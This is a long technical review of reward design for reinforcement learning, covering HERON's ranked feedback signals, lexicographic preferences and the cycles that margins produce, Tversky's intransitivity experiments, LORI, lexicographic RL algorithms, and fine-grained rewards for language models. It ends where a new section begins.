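Wider margins reduce the share of pairs that the most important signal decides and increase the share that HERON discards as full ties. Suppose there are six independent, normally distributed signals. With margins of one standard deviation, the most important signal decides 48% of pairs, the next 25% and the third 13%, and HERON discards about 2%. With margins of two standard deviations, the most important signal decides only 16%, and HERON discards 36%. But in the traffic experiment, Bukharin and colleagues found that each level decided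 a roughly similar share of pairs, and they take this as support for using one standard deviation.

The HERON paper also reports that margins from zero to two standard deviations work well. This makes HERON easier to use, but it leaves unclear how much the signals ranked below the top one contribute. If a margin of zero works well with a finely measured top signal, that signal is probably responsible for most of HERON's performance.

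A standard deviation isn't always a sensible margin. It is harmless for a pass-or-fail signal, because the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so a pass always beats a fail. But the published code experiment ranked the share of tests passed first. With a 20-point margin, a program that passes every test would tie on that signal with one that passes 85%. The 2023 version avoided this by ranking "passes all tests" first and the share of tests passed second. Margins can also produce circular labels, which no single reward can reproduce.

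### Traffic lights

Traffic control suits HERON well because it has six feedback signals and no agreed way to trade them off. Bukharin and colleagues simulated four intersections in a two-by-two grid, with 400-metre roads and 700 cars an hour entering each incoming lane. Each intersection had its own agent, which chose an action every second. The ranking put queue length first and waiting time second.

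Bukharin and colleagues scored the trained policies with the hand-tuned weighted sum described earlier. One baseline was a policy trained directly on that sum. Another used HERON's ranking to build a new weighted sum, with normalised signals and weights of β, β², β³ and so on. If β is 0.5, each signal has half the weight of the one ranked above it. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 1. They also tested ensembles, which train a separate policy on each signal and combine their choices of action.

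HERON scored higher than all of these, including the policy trained on the scoring formula itself (p < 0.005 on a t-test). No policy could outscore one that optimised the formula perfectly, so the result shows that HERON's learned reward was easier to optimise within the training time of three episodes of 3,000 steps, not that HERON had a better goal. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a large change in one signal can get lost in a weighted sum, and that the learned reward is smoother. A reward that is easier to optimise is still useful, but the gap might shrink with longer training.

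The evidence that people can steer the policy by changing the ranking is more useful. Bukharin and colleagues always ranked the number of cars passing through first, and put queue length, waiting time or delay second. Policies did much better on each of these measures when it was ranked second, and in the 2023 experiments a similar number of cars got through in every case. In the language-model experiment, by contrast, halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. However, performance became unstable when waiting time was ranked low, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to policies that leave some cars waiting for a long time.

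They also argue that HERON is robust to changes in the scale of the signals. To test this, they changed the speed limit from 35 miles per hour to 25, 30, 40 or 45 halfway through training. HERON reached a high reward in all four cases. A policy trained on a weighted sum was sensitive to the change at its usual learning rate of 10⁻³. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ it was more stable, but it learned slowly and ended with a lower reward. They don't report any rate in between, which may have worked better.

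HERON's labels are independent of the signals' scale only if the margins change in proportion. Suppose two trajectories differ by 15 on a signal with a margin of 20, so they tie. If rush hour doubles every value, they differ by 30, and one of them wins unless the margin has doubled too. Recalculating the margin from the standard deviation of new trajectories solves this. A developer could renormalise the signals in a weighted sum just as often, and that might remove much of HERON's advantage. The speed-limit test can't show whether it would, because a new speed limit changes traffic flow as well as the size of the signals.

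### Code generation

The code experiment used CodeT5+, an open model for writing programs. Bukharin and colleagues first trained it to imitate expert solutions, then sampled 20 programs for each training problem and used them for reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting model on 5,000 problems from APPS, with 200 programs per problem. They measured Pass@K, the percentage of problems that at least one of K programs solves.

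Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with CodeRL's reward and with one based on PPOCoder, a 2023 system. The PPOCoder-based reward is CodeRL's plus a weight λ times the program's similarity to expert solutions, measured by how much grammatical structure they share. Bukharin and colleagues left out the original PPOCoder's other signals because tuning them would have taken too many resources.

| Measure | HERON | CodeRL | PPOCoder (simplified) |
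|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| Pass@5 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| Pass@10 | 5.71 | 5.57 | 4.19 |
| Pass@20 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 5.50 |
| Pass@50 | 10.19 | 9.81 | 7.62 |

HERON beats CodeRL by 0.01 percentage points at Pass@1, or about 100 more correct programs out of a million, and by 0.38 points at Pass@50, or 19 more solved problems out of 5,000. Bukharin and colleagues report that the gains at larger K are statistically significant (p < 0.05). They suggest, plausibly, that CodeRL's training concentrates on a narrow set of approaches because it gives a high reward only to programs that pass every test, whereas HERON encourages more variety because it can also reward a promising program that fails some tests. The variety helps a developer who can generate and test 50 programs, but makes almost no difference to someone who generates only one.

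The 2023 results support this interpretation. With an older model, CodeT5-large, Bukharin and colleagues found that HERON scored lower than CodeRL at Pass@1 (1.28 against 1.37) but higher at Pass@50 (8.55 against 8.17). They also tested the models on MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems that they hadn't trained on. HERON trailed CodeRL at Pass@10 (16.43 against 17.30) but led at Pass@100 (34.60 against 33.40). With the newer model, HERON led on MBPP even at Pass@1 (7.40 against 6.58). So the benefit of variety appeared with both models, while the single-attempt result depended on the model and the test set.

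Some of the other code results are less reliable. The published paper includes a test in which the model submits only programs that pass the example tests in the prompt, and HERON leads CodeRL by 9.43 to 8.96 at Pass@20. But the scores for HERON, CodeRL and PPOCoder in this test match the 2023 scores for the older model in every printed digit, so they are probably the old results rather than independent evidence about the newer model.

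PPOCoder's Pass@1 score is also strange because it is lower than the 1.59 that the model achieved through imitation alone. One of the values tried for λ was 0.001, which makes the reward almost identical to CodeRL's, so a well-tuned version should have scored close to 1.71. Either λ was poorly chosen or results vary so much between training runs that a difference of 0.01 points is meaningless.

The code version of HERON also supplements its ranking with a hand-set scale much like CodeRL's, though with only one number to tune. After fitting the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues multiply each program's reward by α³ if the program passes every test, α² if it fails a test, and α if it produces an error. They try α = 1, 2 and 3. With α = 2, the multipliers are 8, 4 and 2.

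The rescaling works as intended only if the learned rewards are positive. If a correct program and a crashing one both had a reward of −1, the correct program would end up with −8 and the crashing one with −2. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine where zero is, so a developer who copies this step should first shift the rewards to make them positive.

In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues used an earlier form of the rescaling and found that HERON performed on par with the hand-written rewards for every α they tried, and that tuning α could improve it. The ranking alone therefore seems to give a reward about as good as CodeRL's, without anyone having to choose four reward values. The small lead in the table may come partly from the rescaling.

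### Language-model responses

Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on general instructions using Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, and HelpSteer, a dataset of responses scored from 0 to 4 on five qualities. They ranked correctness first, followed by helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After fine-tuning Phi-2 on HelpSteer, they used HERON's rule to label pairs of responses and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

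The baselines combined the five scores into a weighted sum, with either equal weights or weights that decreased down the ranking. They used a different training algorithm, REINFORCE, which makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward. Three reward models and the language model Claude 3 Sonnet then compared each trained model with the fine-tuned Phi-2 it had started from. The table gives the trained models' win rates in per cent.

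| Method | RLHF-Flow | PairRM | Eurus-7B | Claude 3 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, REINFORCE | 54.7 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Decreasing weights, REINFORCE | 59.2 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| HERON, DPO | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

HERON's average lead of 7.5 points is the largest in any of the language experiments, and all four judges agree on it. Bukharin and colleagues think the ranking captures human principles better than a weighted sum does. But the experiment changes both how the scores are combined and the training algorithm, so DPO could be responsible for much or all of the gain.

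The two baselines give some reason to suspect this. They differ only in whether the weights follow the ranking, and using the ranking raised the average win rate by just 1 point. Two of the four judges preferred the version with equal weights. A fairer test would use the weighted sums to label the pairs and train on those labels with DPO too. It would need no new annotations, since HelpSteer already contains the scores.

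This experiment also differs from the others in the cost of obtaining its signals. Annotators had to score every response on five qualities, so HERON replaced only the human work of combining those scores. If no such dataset existed, asking people to compare responses directly could well be cheaper.

### Simulated robots

The robot experiments test HERON on tasks with no obvious ranking. Each task's true reward is a weighted sum of signals such as progress, energy use and whether the joints have reached their limits. The table shows each policy's true reward, apparently scaled to a maximum of 1. The weighted-sum baseline again gives smaller weights to lower-ranked signals.

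| Training reward | Ant | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

HERON clearly outperforms the weighted sum on Ant and Hopper. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that it always does, but the differences on the other two tasks are only 0.01, and on Half-Cheetah each score has a reported spread of 0.04. They also acknowledge in the 2024 version of the paper that HERON cannot always match the true reward, and on Half-Cheetah it falls short by a third. That task has only two signals, progress and energy use, so a good policy may depend on how much progress is worth a given amount of energy, which a ranking can't express.

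The rankings may also have been better than a developer could produce in practice. For two simpler control tasks in the 2023 version, one of them Pendulum, Bukharin and colleagues ordered the signals by the size of their weights in the true reward. A developer who needs HERON wouldn't have those weights.

The 2023 paper also compares HERON with learning from direct comparisons on Pendulum. A simulated person preferred whichever trajectory had the higher true reward, and HERON's policy did as well as one trained on those preferences. Bukharin and colleagues caution that this won't hold in every environment.

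### Training time and tuning

Fitting the reward model makes HERON about 25% slower than training on a weighted sum. To reduce this slowdown in the traffic task, Bukharin and colleagues updated the reward model less and less often as training went on.

HERON's extra training time per run is worthwhile if it needs fewer runs. In the traffic task, Bukharin and colleagues compared how quickly each method found a good policy as they tried more settings. One version of HERON was given the full ranking. Another was given the three most important signals but not their order, which leaves six orders to try. Both did significantly better than the weighted sum with decreasing weights. The researchers also dropped the ranking and searched for weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to choose the next one. This found good policies but took 5 to 15 times as many trials as HERON. Since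 each HERON run takes 1.25 times as long, HERON reduced total training time by a factor of roughly 4 to 12.

This is probably the strongest practical argument for HERON, although it comes from a single task. The comparison also leaves out the time people would spend evaluating trials under either method, because a known formula scored each trial automatically. In a real project without such a formula, a person would have to examine every trained policy and decide whether it was good enough, so running fewer trials would also save human time.

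The experiments don't test whether people find it easier to rank signals than to choose weights, though this seems likely, especially when the signals have different units. But people may disagree about the order, or change their minds when they see the resulting policy. They would also need to understand the margins, since even the top-ranked signal has little influence if its margin is so wide that most pairs tie on it.

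### When the ranking is unclear or incomplete

Bukharin and colleagues recommend HERON for tasks where several signals are available and someone can rank them. They don't present it as a general solution, since some tasks have no obvious ranking and HERON isn't designed for problems where the developer wants to explore many trade-offs between conflicting goals.

HERON also can't make up for a missing signal. If none of the measurements reflects whether code is readable, no ranking of them will produce readable code. Bukharin and colleagues think human comparisons would probably be the best choice then, despite their cost. They also suggest a hybrid that puts human judgement at the top of the ranking and automatic signals below it. A person would say which of two programs is better overall, and test results would be used only if the person saw no difference. This would still require human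 labels, but pairs that would otherwise be ties could be used.

When two signals are nearly equal in importance, Bukharin and colleagues propose swapping their order with some probability each time the rule compares a pair. Suppose speed and brevity matter about equally, program X is faster, program Y is shorter, and both differences exceed the margins. If the rule puts speed first in half of the comparisons, X and Y each win half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal rewards. If it puts speed first in 70% of them, X wins 70% of the time, and the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

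The swap probability therefore acts much like a weight that someone has to choose. It is easier to interpret than an ordinary weight because it doesn't depend on the units of the signals, but it doesn't reflect the size of the differences. X would have the same 0.85 advantage whether it was twice as fast as Y or a hundred times as fast, as long as both differences were larger than the margins. Bukharin and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, so it isn't clear how well it would work when several signals are close in importance.

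## Checking whether one reward can express the ranking

HERON's reward model gives every trajectory a single number, which it learns from the labels of a ranking with margins. For some rankings, no set of numbers agrees with all the labels. The reward model still trains on them, but it gets some comparisons wrong however long it trains. Whether this happens depends on how finely the criteria vary and how the ranking treats small differences.

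### Strict lexicographic order

When every margin is zero, HERON's rule gives a strict lexicographic order. It works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share their first letter.

In the 1950s, the economist Gerard Debreu worked out conditions under which a real-valued function can represent a preference order. Lexicographic order on continuous criteria is the classic case where no such function exists. The proof is short:

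1. Suppose a reward U(x, y) did represent the order, where x is the score on the first criterion and y the score on the second.
2. For every x, U(x, 1) is greater than U(x, 0). There is a gap between these two numbers, and every gap contains a fraction.
3. If x is less than z, then U(x, 1) is less than U(z, 0). The gaps for different values of x therefore don't overlap, so each contains a different fraction.
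4. This would give every x its own fraction. But a continuous scale has uncountably many values, and there are only countably many fractions.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) note in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that k rewards in lexicographic order cannot represent a lexicographic order on k + 1 continuous criteria, so representing such an order requires at least one reward per criterion.

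### The weight that a finite ranking needs

Real measurements usually take a limited number of values, and a weighted sum can then reproduce the ranking. Suppose that different values of the first criterion are always at least g apart, and that R is the distance between the lowest and highest values of the second. With the reward r = wz₁ + z₂, a trajectory that wins on the first criterion gains at least wg there and loses at most R on the second. It always gets the higher reward if

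w > R/g.

For example, a program might be scored on the share of ten tests it passes, which changes in steps of 0.1, and then on quality from 0 to 4. The weight on tests has to exceed 4/0.1 = 40. At a weight of 41, a program that passes seven tests with a quality of 0 gets 28.7, and one that passes six with a quality of 4 gets 28.6. At a weight of 39, the same programs get 27.3 and 27.4, so they are ranked in the wrong order.

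The weights grow quickly as criteria are added. If every criterion runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the smallest whole-number weights that preserve a strict ranking are 1, 11, 121 and so on, the place values in base 11. With six criteria, as in the traffic task, the top weight would be 161,051. The steepest weighted sum that Bukharin and colleagues tried on that task gave each signal ten times the weight of the next, so it could only approximate a strict ranking.

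A weight of 41 gets the order right but leaves the second criterion with almost no effect on learning. Suppose the share of tests passed has a standard deviation of 0.3, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Quality then accounts for 0.7% of the variance in the reward, and after normalisation an extra point of quality changes the reward by only 0.08. However, if all the attempts in a group pass the same number of tests, their rewards differ only in quality, and a training method that normalises rewards within each group gives quality its full effect.

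A developer can also make the first criterion coarser. If it records only whether a program passes every test, g is 1 and the weight only has to exceed 4. Gates in rubric rewards, which the next section covers, rely on a similar condition. With the coarser criterion, however, the reward no longer distinguishes a program that passes nine tests from one that passes none, which brings back the problem of sparse reward.

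### How margins create cycles

Margins seem to solve the problem, because they let the second criterion matter without a huge weight on the first. But they can produce labels that contradict each other. Take two criteria with margins of 1 and 0.5, and three trajectories:

| Trajectory | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

A and B differ by 0.6 on the first criterion, which is within the margin, so they tie there and A wins on the second. B beats C in the same way. But A and C differ by 1.2 on the first criterion, which is more than the margin, so C beats A.

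No single reward can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A Bradley-Terry fit to these three labels gives all three trajectories the same reward, because the three reward gaps (A minus B, B minus C, C minus A) always add up to zero and the average loss is lowest when the gaps are equal, so each must be zero. The loss is then ln 2, or 0.69 per label, the same as guessing. More labels for these pairs wouldn't help, since the rule always gives the same answers.

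In a larger dataset, comparisons with other trajectories would separate A, B and C. Their order would then depend partly on which other trajectories the policy happened to produce, and the person who wrote the ranking does not control that.

Cycles are rare when the criteria are unrelated. If two normally distributed signals are independent, and the margin is one standard deviation on the first and zero on the second, about 3% of random triples form a cycle. The share is 17% if the second signal instead falls exactly as the first rises. So the labels are least consistent when the criteria conflict, which is when the ranking matters most.

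A developer can check for cycles before training anything. Label every pair among n trajectories, and let wᵢ be the number of comparisons that trajectory i wins. If every pair has a winner, the number of cyclic triples is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

For A, B and C, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. A count of zero also rules out longer cycles, because when every pair of trajectories has been compared, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If some pairs tie on every criterion, the formula doesn't apply, but a standard graph search can still detect cycles.

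Rounding is a simple way to prevent cycles. If the rule sorts first-criterion scores into fixed bins of width 1 and compares the bins, A and B fall into one bin and C into the next. The order is then C, A, B, and the weight bound applies again with g = 1. However, scores of 0.99 and 1.01 now count as different, while 0.01 and 0.99 count as the same. For training a reward model, this is usually a smaller problem than cycles because the labels are at least consistent.

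### Tversky's experiments

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of cycle in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), where he called the rule behind it a lexicographic semiorder. In his example, an employer cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer treats applicants within 3 IQ points of each other as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. This sensible-sounding rule leads to a cycle when the applicants are spaced like A, B and C.

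To see whether people choose like this, Tversky offered Harvard students pairs of gambles. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. After a first session with 18 students, he picked the eight who seemed likely to produce cycles and had them choose between each pair 20 times over five weeks.

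Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices. One of them chose the larger prize in every neighbouring pair at least 75% of the time, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Among 36 other students, 13 met Tversky's criterion for a cycle with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability between gambles.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected students who seemed likely to choose in cycles, 15 out of 36, and built the applicants' profiles around each student's apparent margin. About 31% of triples were cyclic, compared with 20% expected from a consistent but noisy chooser. None of the students had noticed their cycles, and some flatly denied that they could have any. One student, after Tversky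 explained the rule to him, called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

The evidence for cycles is weaker than it first looked. Tversky had reported significant cycles for five of the eight gamblers. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, recount that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test. Their corrected test left one gambler with significant cycles, and more accurate methods give three. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that unambiguous evidence of cycles is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder. However, when Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data together with data from four replications, a model with cycles fitted best for two-thirds of the participants for whom their models made predictions.

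So it isn't clear how often people really choose this way. But HERON's rule does so by construction, and the students' reactions suggest that a person who supplies a ranking and margins won't foresee the cycles.

Cycles can still occur if small differences count for very little instead of being ignored. Tversky also studied a broader family of rules that allows this, in which each criterion contributes an increasing function of the difference between the two options on that criterion, and the first option wins if the total is positive. He proved that, with three or more criteria, such a rule avoids cycles only if every function is linear. The rule is then a weighted sum, although the designer can still rescale each criterion beforehand, for example by taking its logarithm. With two criteria, the functions can be curved as long as they have the same shape up to a change of units.

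### Learning several ordered rewards

If one number can't express the preferences, a developer can learn several and keep them in order. Hüyük and colleagues do this with a method called LORI. It assumes k reward functions, each with a margin εᵢ and a reliability αᵢ. The probability that A is clearly better than B on reward i is

P(A beats B on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ))).

The probability that B is clearly better has the same form with A and B swapped, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie on i. The person prefers A if A wins on the first reward, or ties there and wins on the second, and so on:

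P(A preferred to B) = Σᵢ P(A beats B on i) × Πⱼ﹤ᵢ P(tie on j).

With one reward and a margin of zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The formula also reduces to HERON's labelling rule when measured signals replace the learned rewards, the margins stay fixed and α grows without limit. The probability of a win goes to 1 when a difference exceeds its margin, and the probability of a tie goes to 1 when it falls short. All terms of the sum then go to 0 except the one for the first signal on which the trajectories differ by more than the margin. If they tie on every signal, every term goes to 0, and HERON discards the pair. For the trajectories in the table above, α = 10 already gives A over B and B over C a probability of 0.98, and C over A a probability of 0.88.

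LORI can therefore reproduce a cycle. Hüyük and colleagues prove that a single reward can't, even with noisy answers. If A beats B more than half the time, A's reward must be higher than B's by more than the margin. If B also beats C more than half the time, A's reward is higher than C's by more than twice the margin, so A also beats C more than half the time. Their example of a cycle with two rewards doesn't work with the printed value of α = 1, because two of the three probabilities that should exceed 0.5 are only 0.48. With α = 2, all three are about 0.6, so the argument holds.

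HERON gets the signals, their order and the margins from a person, while LORI infers them all from comparisons by gradient descent. The developer chooses only k, and Hüyük and colleagues argue that a small k is enough because few decisions reach the third or fourth criterion.

The first test of LORI used simulated cancer treatment. Chemotherapy shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count, and the simulated clinicians wanted to keep the average count above 5 before reducing tumour volume. Their treatment was far from ideal because they picked an action at random half the time. After training on 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI predicted new comparisons with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. A policy trained on LORI's rewards won 71.5% of comparisons against the simulated clinicians, while the policy from the single reward won 65.7% and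 the best possible policy won 75.1%.

The test somewhat favoured LORI because the simulated experts answered according to LORI's own formula. The results show that the method can recover ordered rewards when they exist. The gap between LORI and the single reward was smaller when Hüyük and colleagues generated the preferences from one reward instead.

The second application used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019. It covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received an organ and others who were waiting. Hüyük and colleagues described each patient by need (how soon they would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days the organ would add). The single reward traded one day of need for 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference between patients. LORI put need first, with a margin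 of about 65 days, and benefit second. This fits the allocation process, in which the system offered organs to the sickest patients first and doctors could then decline an offer in the hope of a more suitable organ.

Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, but their fitted formula is much less decisive. If one patient's need is 100 days greater and the other's benefit is enormous, the formula gives the needier patient only about a 62% probability of being preferred. Real allocation also depends on factors like blood group and distance, which the model leaves out and so treats as noise. The ordering of the two criteria is informative, but it describes what the system did in 2019, so a developer who wants to know how organs should be allocated would have to ask people.

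### Training on ordered rewards

Standard reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so a developer with several rewards ranked by priority needs a different training algorithm. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proposes two families of such algorithms. The first learns a separate Q-value for each reward. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose first Q-value is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among those, it keeps the ones within τ of the best second Q-value, and so on. For example, if three actions have first Q-values of 5, 4.95 and 3 and second Q-values of 1, 4 and 9, an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 eliminates the third action and then picks the second.

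This procedure can't cycle among options, because it filters the whole set instead of comparing pairs. However, adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can reverse its choice between two others. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier table are actions and the tolerances are 1 and 0.5. If only A and B are available, the agent picks A. If C is also available, A's first score is more than 1 below the best, so A is eliminated and the agent picks B.

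Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying all of them, and the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of any two actions. Nobody can check the last condition in advance. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest difference above zero, because the condition would otherwise rule out exact ties, and with such a small tolerance the second reward matters only when there is a tie.

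For larger tolerances they prove a weaker result. In the long run, the policy falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the first two rewards. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10, compared with a total of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step. The result doesn't cover the third reward or any below it.

Their second family adjusts the policy directly. It improves each reward on the condition that the more important ones don't fall by more than a small tolerance. A multiplier on each condition rises while the policy violates it and falls when the policy satisfies it with a margin. The update is still a weighted sum of the objectives, but the algorithm adjusts the weights during training, so nobody has to fix a ratio of 40 at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the underlying algorithm finds an optimum for one reward, the ordered version finds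 a lexicographic optimum, up to errors that depend on how flexible the networks are.

They tested both families on three tasks where safety came first and performance second. The results were mixed:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe zone.** Most methods learned to be safe. The Q-value method earned the most reward of these, and the two policy methods gave up some reward to reduce the safety cost further.
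- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** The Q-value method was the safest but earned no reward at all. The two policy methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the rival algorithms.
- **Driving through a busy intersection.** Every method crashed about as often as a random driver, but they all got better at reaching the destination.

Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, because the agent still improves on its second objective when the first is too hard. That is reasonable when the objectives are speed and comfort, but if the first objective is avoiding collisions, a developer would probably prefer the agent to stop.

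Thresholded lexicographic order replaces tolerances with fixed thresholds. For each criterion, the person states a level beyond which further improvement doesn't matter, such as arriving within 30 minutes. The rule caps each score at its threshold and applies ordinary lexicographic order to the capped scores, so it can't create cycles. With a threshold of 1 on the first criterion, the earlier trajectories rank C, B, A. Below that threshold, however, any difference on the first criterion still overrides all the other criteria.

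The usual way to train on such an order is a variant of Q-learning, but Tercan and Prabhu (2024) show in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that it can fail on very simple problems. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. That equation doesn't hold for thresholded orders, so the variant loses the usual guarantee of convergence.

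Their example is a small maze where reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles second. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and the threshold is also 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, only the final step into the goal has a value of 1, and every earlier step is worth 0.9 or less. The first objective therefore stays below its threshold until that final step, so the agent takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1, because the agent could always reach the goal later. It can then avoid bad tiles forever without going to the goal.

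Tercan and Prabhu's alternative finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and changes the policy to improve it. If that change would harm a more important objective, the algorithm adjusts the change until it no longer does harm, with a safety margin that the developer sets. In a maze, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when avoiding bad tiles came first, and 4 of 10 did when reaching the goal came first. This is progress on problems where the older method fails, but even in a maze, a developer would need several runs to get one good policy. When the most important objective takes only a few values, a standard algorithm with a large weight or coarse bins will probably be more reliable.

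## Combining an overall judgement with separate criteria

A holistic reward gives a language model's answer one overall score, which doesn't show what was wrong with a poor answer. Separate scores for accuracy, relevance and completeness do, but a developer has to combine them before training. HERON avoided the problem on the HelpSteer data by using the scores only to label pairs of responses. Other methods calculate a reward from the scores directly, in one of four ways:

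| Method | Reward for a response |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Each score times its weight, added up |
| Threshold, then add | The holistic reward alone if it is low, or the holistic reward plus other scores if it is high |
| Gate | Zero if the response fails an essential criterion, otherwise a weighted sum |
| Statistical model | An estimate of the response's quality, with the scores as evidence |

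### Marking errors where they occur

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used a weighted sum. Their model answered factual questions from a set of passages, and people marked three kinds of error in its answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. A separate reward model learned to detect each kind. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer:

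reward = 0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of factuality scores) + 0.3 × completeness

The policy receives each score at the last token of the text being scored. Suppose an answer has two short sentences, both relevant, and the first is false. The first earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the policy receives the penalty at the end of the false sentence, whereas a holistic reward would arrive only at the end of the answer.

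A simpler experiment shows how much this timing matters. To make a model's text less toxic, Wu and colleagues rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. These rewards add up to the holistic score, apart from a constant, so the two methods differ only in when the reward arrives. They sampled four texts per prompt, took the highest toxicity score among the four, and averaged it across prompts. The average was 0.19 for the original model, 0.13 after training on the holistic score and 0.08 after training on the sentence scores.

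For question answering, they also trained a model on people's overall preferences between answers. Collecting either kind of feedback took about six minutes per question. Human evaluators found fewer errors in the answers from the model with three rewards, and judged them more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, evaluators preferred the model with three rewards on 61 of 200 questions and the other model on 49, a difference that could easily be chance.

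People also seem to judge single criteria more consistently than overall quality. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 71% of the time, but the holistic reward model predicted people's overall preference only 57% of the time.

The designer still has to choose the weights, which made a large difference here. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter. As measured by the reward models, the share of relevant text rose from 43% to 64%, while the share of factually correct sentences fell from 86% to 76%. With no relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the source passages, which gave it a very high completeness score.

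### Adding a criterion only to good responses

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, reused these three reward models but made the holistic reward the main one. Their method, ALaRM, works as follows:

1. Generate two answers to each question, and count how often each candidate criterion disagrees with the holistic reward about which is better. Keep the criterion that disagrees least. Among relevance, factuality, completeness and length, this was factuality.
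2. Normalise the holistic reward. If an answer then scores below 0.6, use that score as its reward. About 30% of the starting model's answers scored above 0.6.
3. If the answer scores above 0.6, pass its factuality scores through a sigmoid, which makes them positive, and add them to the holistic reward.

Suppose answer A has a holistic reward of 0.5 and three true sentences. Answer B has a holistic reward of 0.7, two true sentences and a false one. If the factuality scores are again +1 and −1, the sigmoid turns them into 0.73 and 0.27.

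| Answer | Plain sum | ALaRM |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 | 0.7 + 0.73 + 0.73 + 0.27 = 2.43 |

A plain sum gives a higher reward to the answer without errors, while ALaRM gives a higher reward to the one that scored slightly better overall. The sigmoid ensures that crossing the threshold always increases the reward. Without it, an answer with a holistic reward of 0.7 and three false sentences would get −2.3, so the policy would get a higher reward by staying below the 0.6 threshold. The drawback is that a false sentence adds 0.27 to the reward unless it pulls the holistic reward below the threshold.

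Lai and colleagues trained each model three times and had GPT-3.5 compare the answers. They counted a comparison only if the result stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

| ALaRM compared with training on | ALaRM's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Holistic reward alone | 59.1 ± 1.9 |
| Plain sum of holistic and factuality rewards | 54.0 ± 5.9 |
| Factuality reward alone | 49.2 ± 4.0 |

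ALaRM therefore did not beat training on factuality alone in GPT-3.5's comparisons. Its lead over the plain sum was smaller than the variation between runs, so the threshold itself may have contributed little. In a second experiment, on Spanish-to-English translation, ALaRM won 51% to 52% of comparisons against each alternative, a margin within or close to the variation between runs.

The evidence for the selection step is mixed too. When Lai and colleagues tried each criterion in ALaRM, the GPT-3.5 judge rated completeness and length poorly, as expected from the selection step. But relevance, which the selection step had also rejected, did slightly better than factuality (an average win rate of 55.4% against 54.7%). Choosing criteria by their agreement with the holistic reward also has a more basic limitation, because a criterion must sometimes disagree with that reward to correct its mistakes.

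### Where the criteria come from and who scores them

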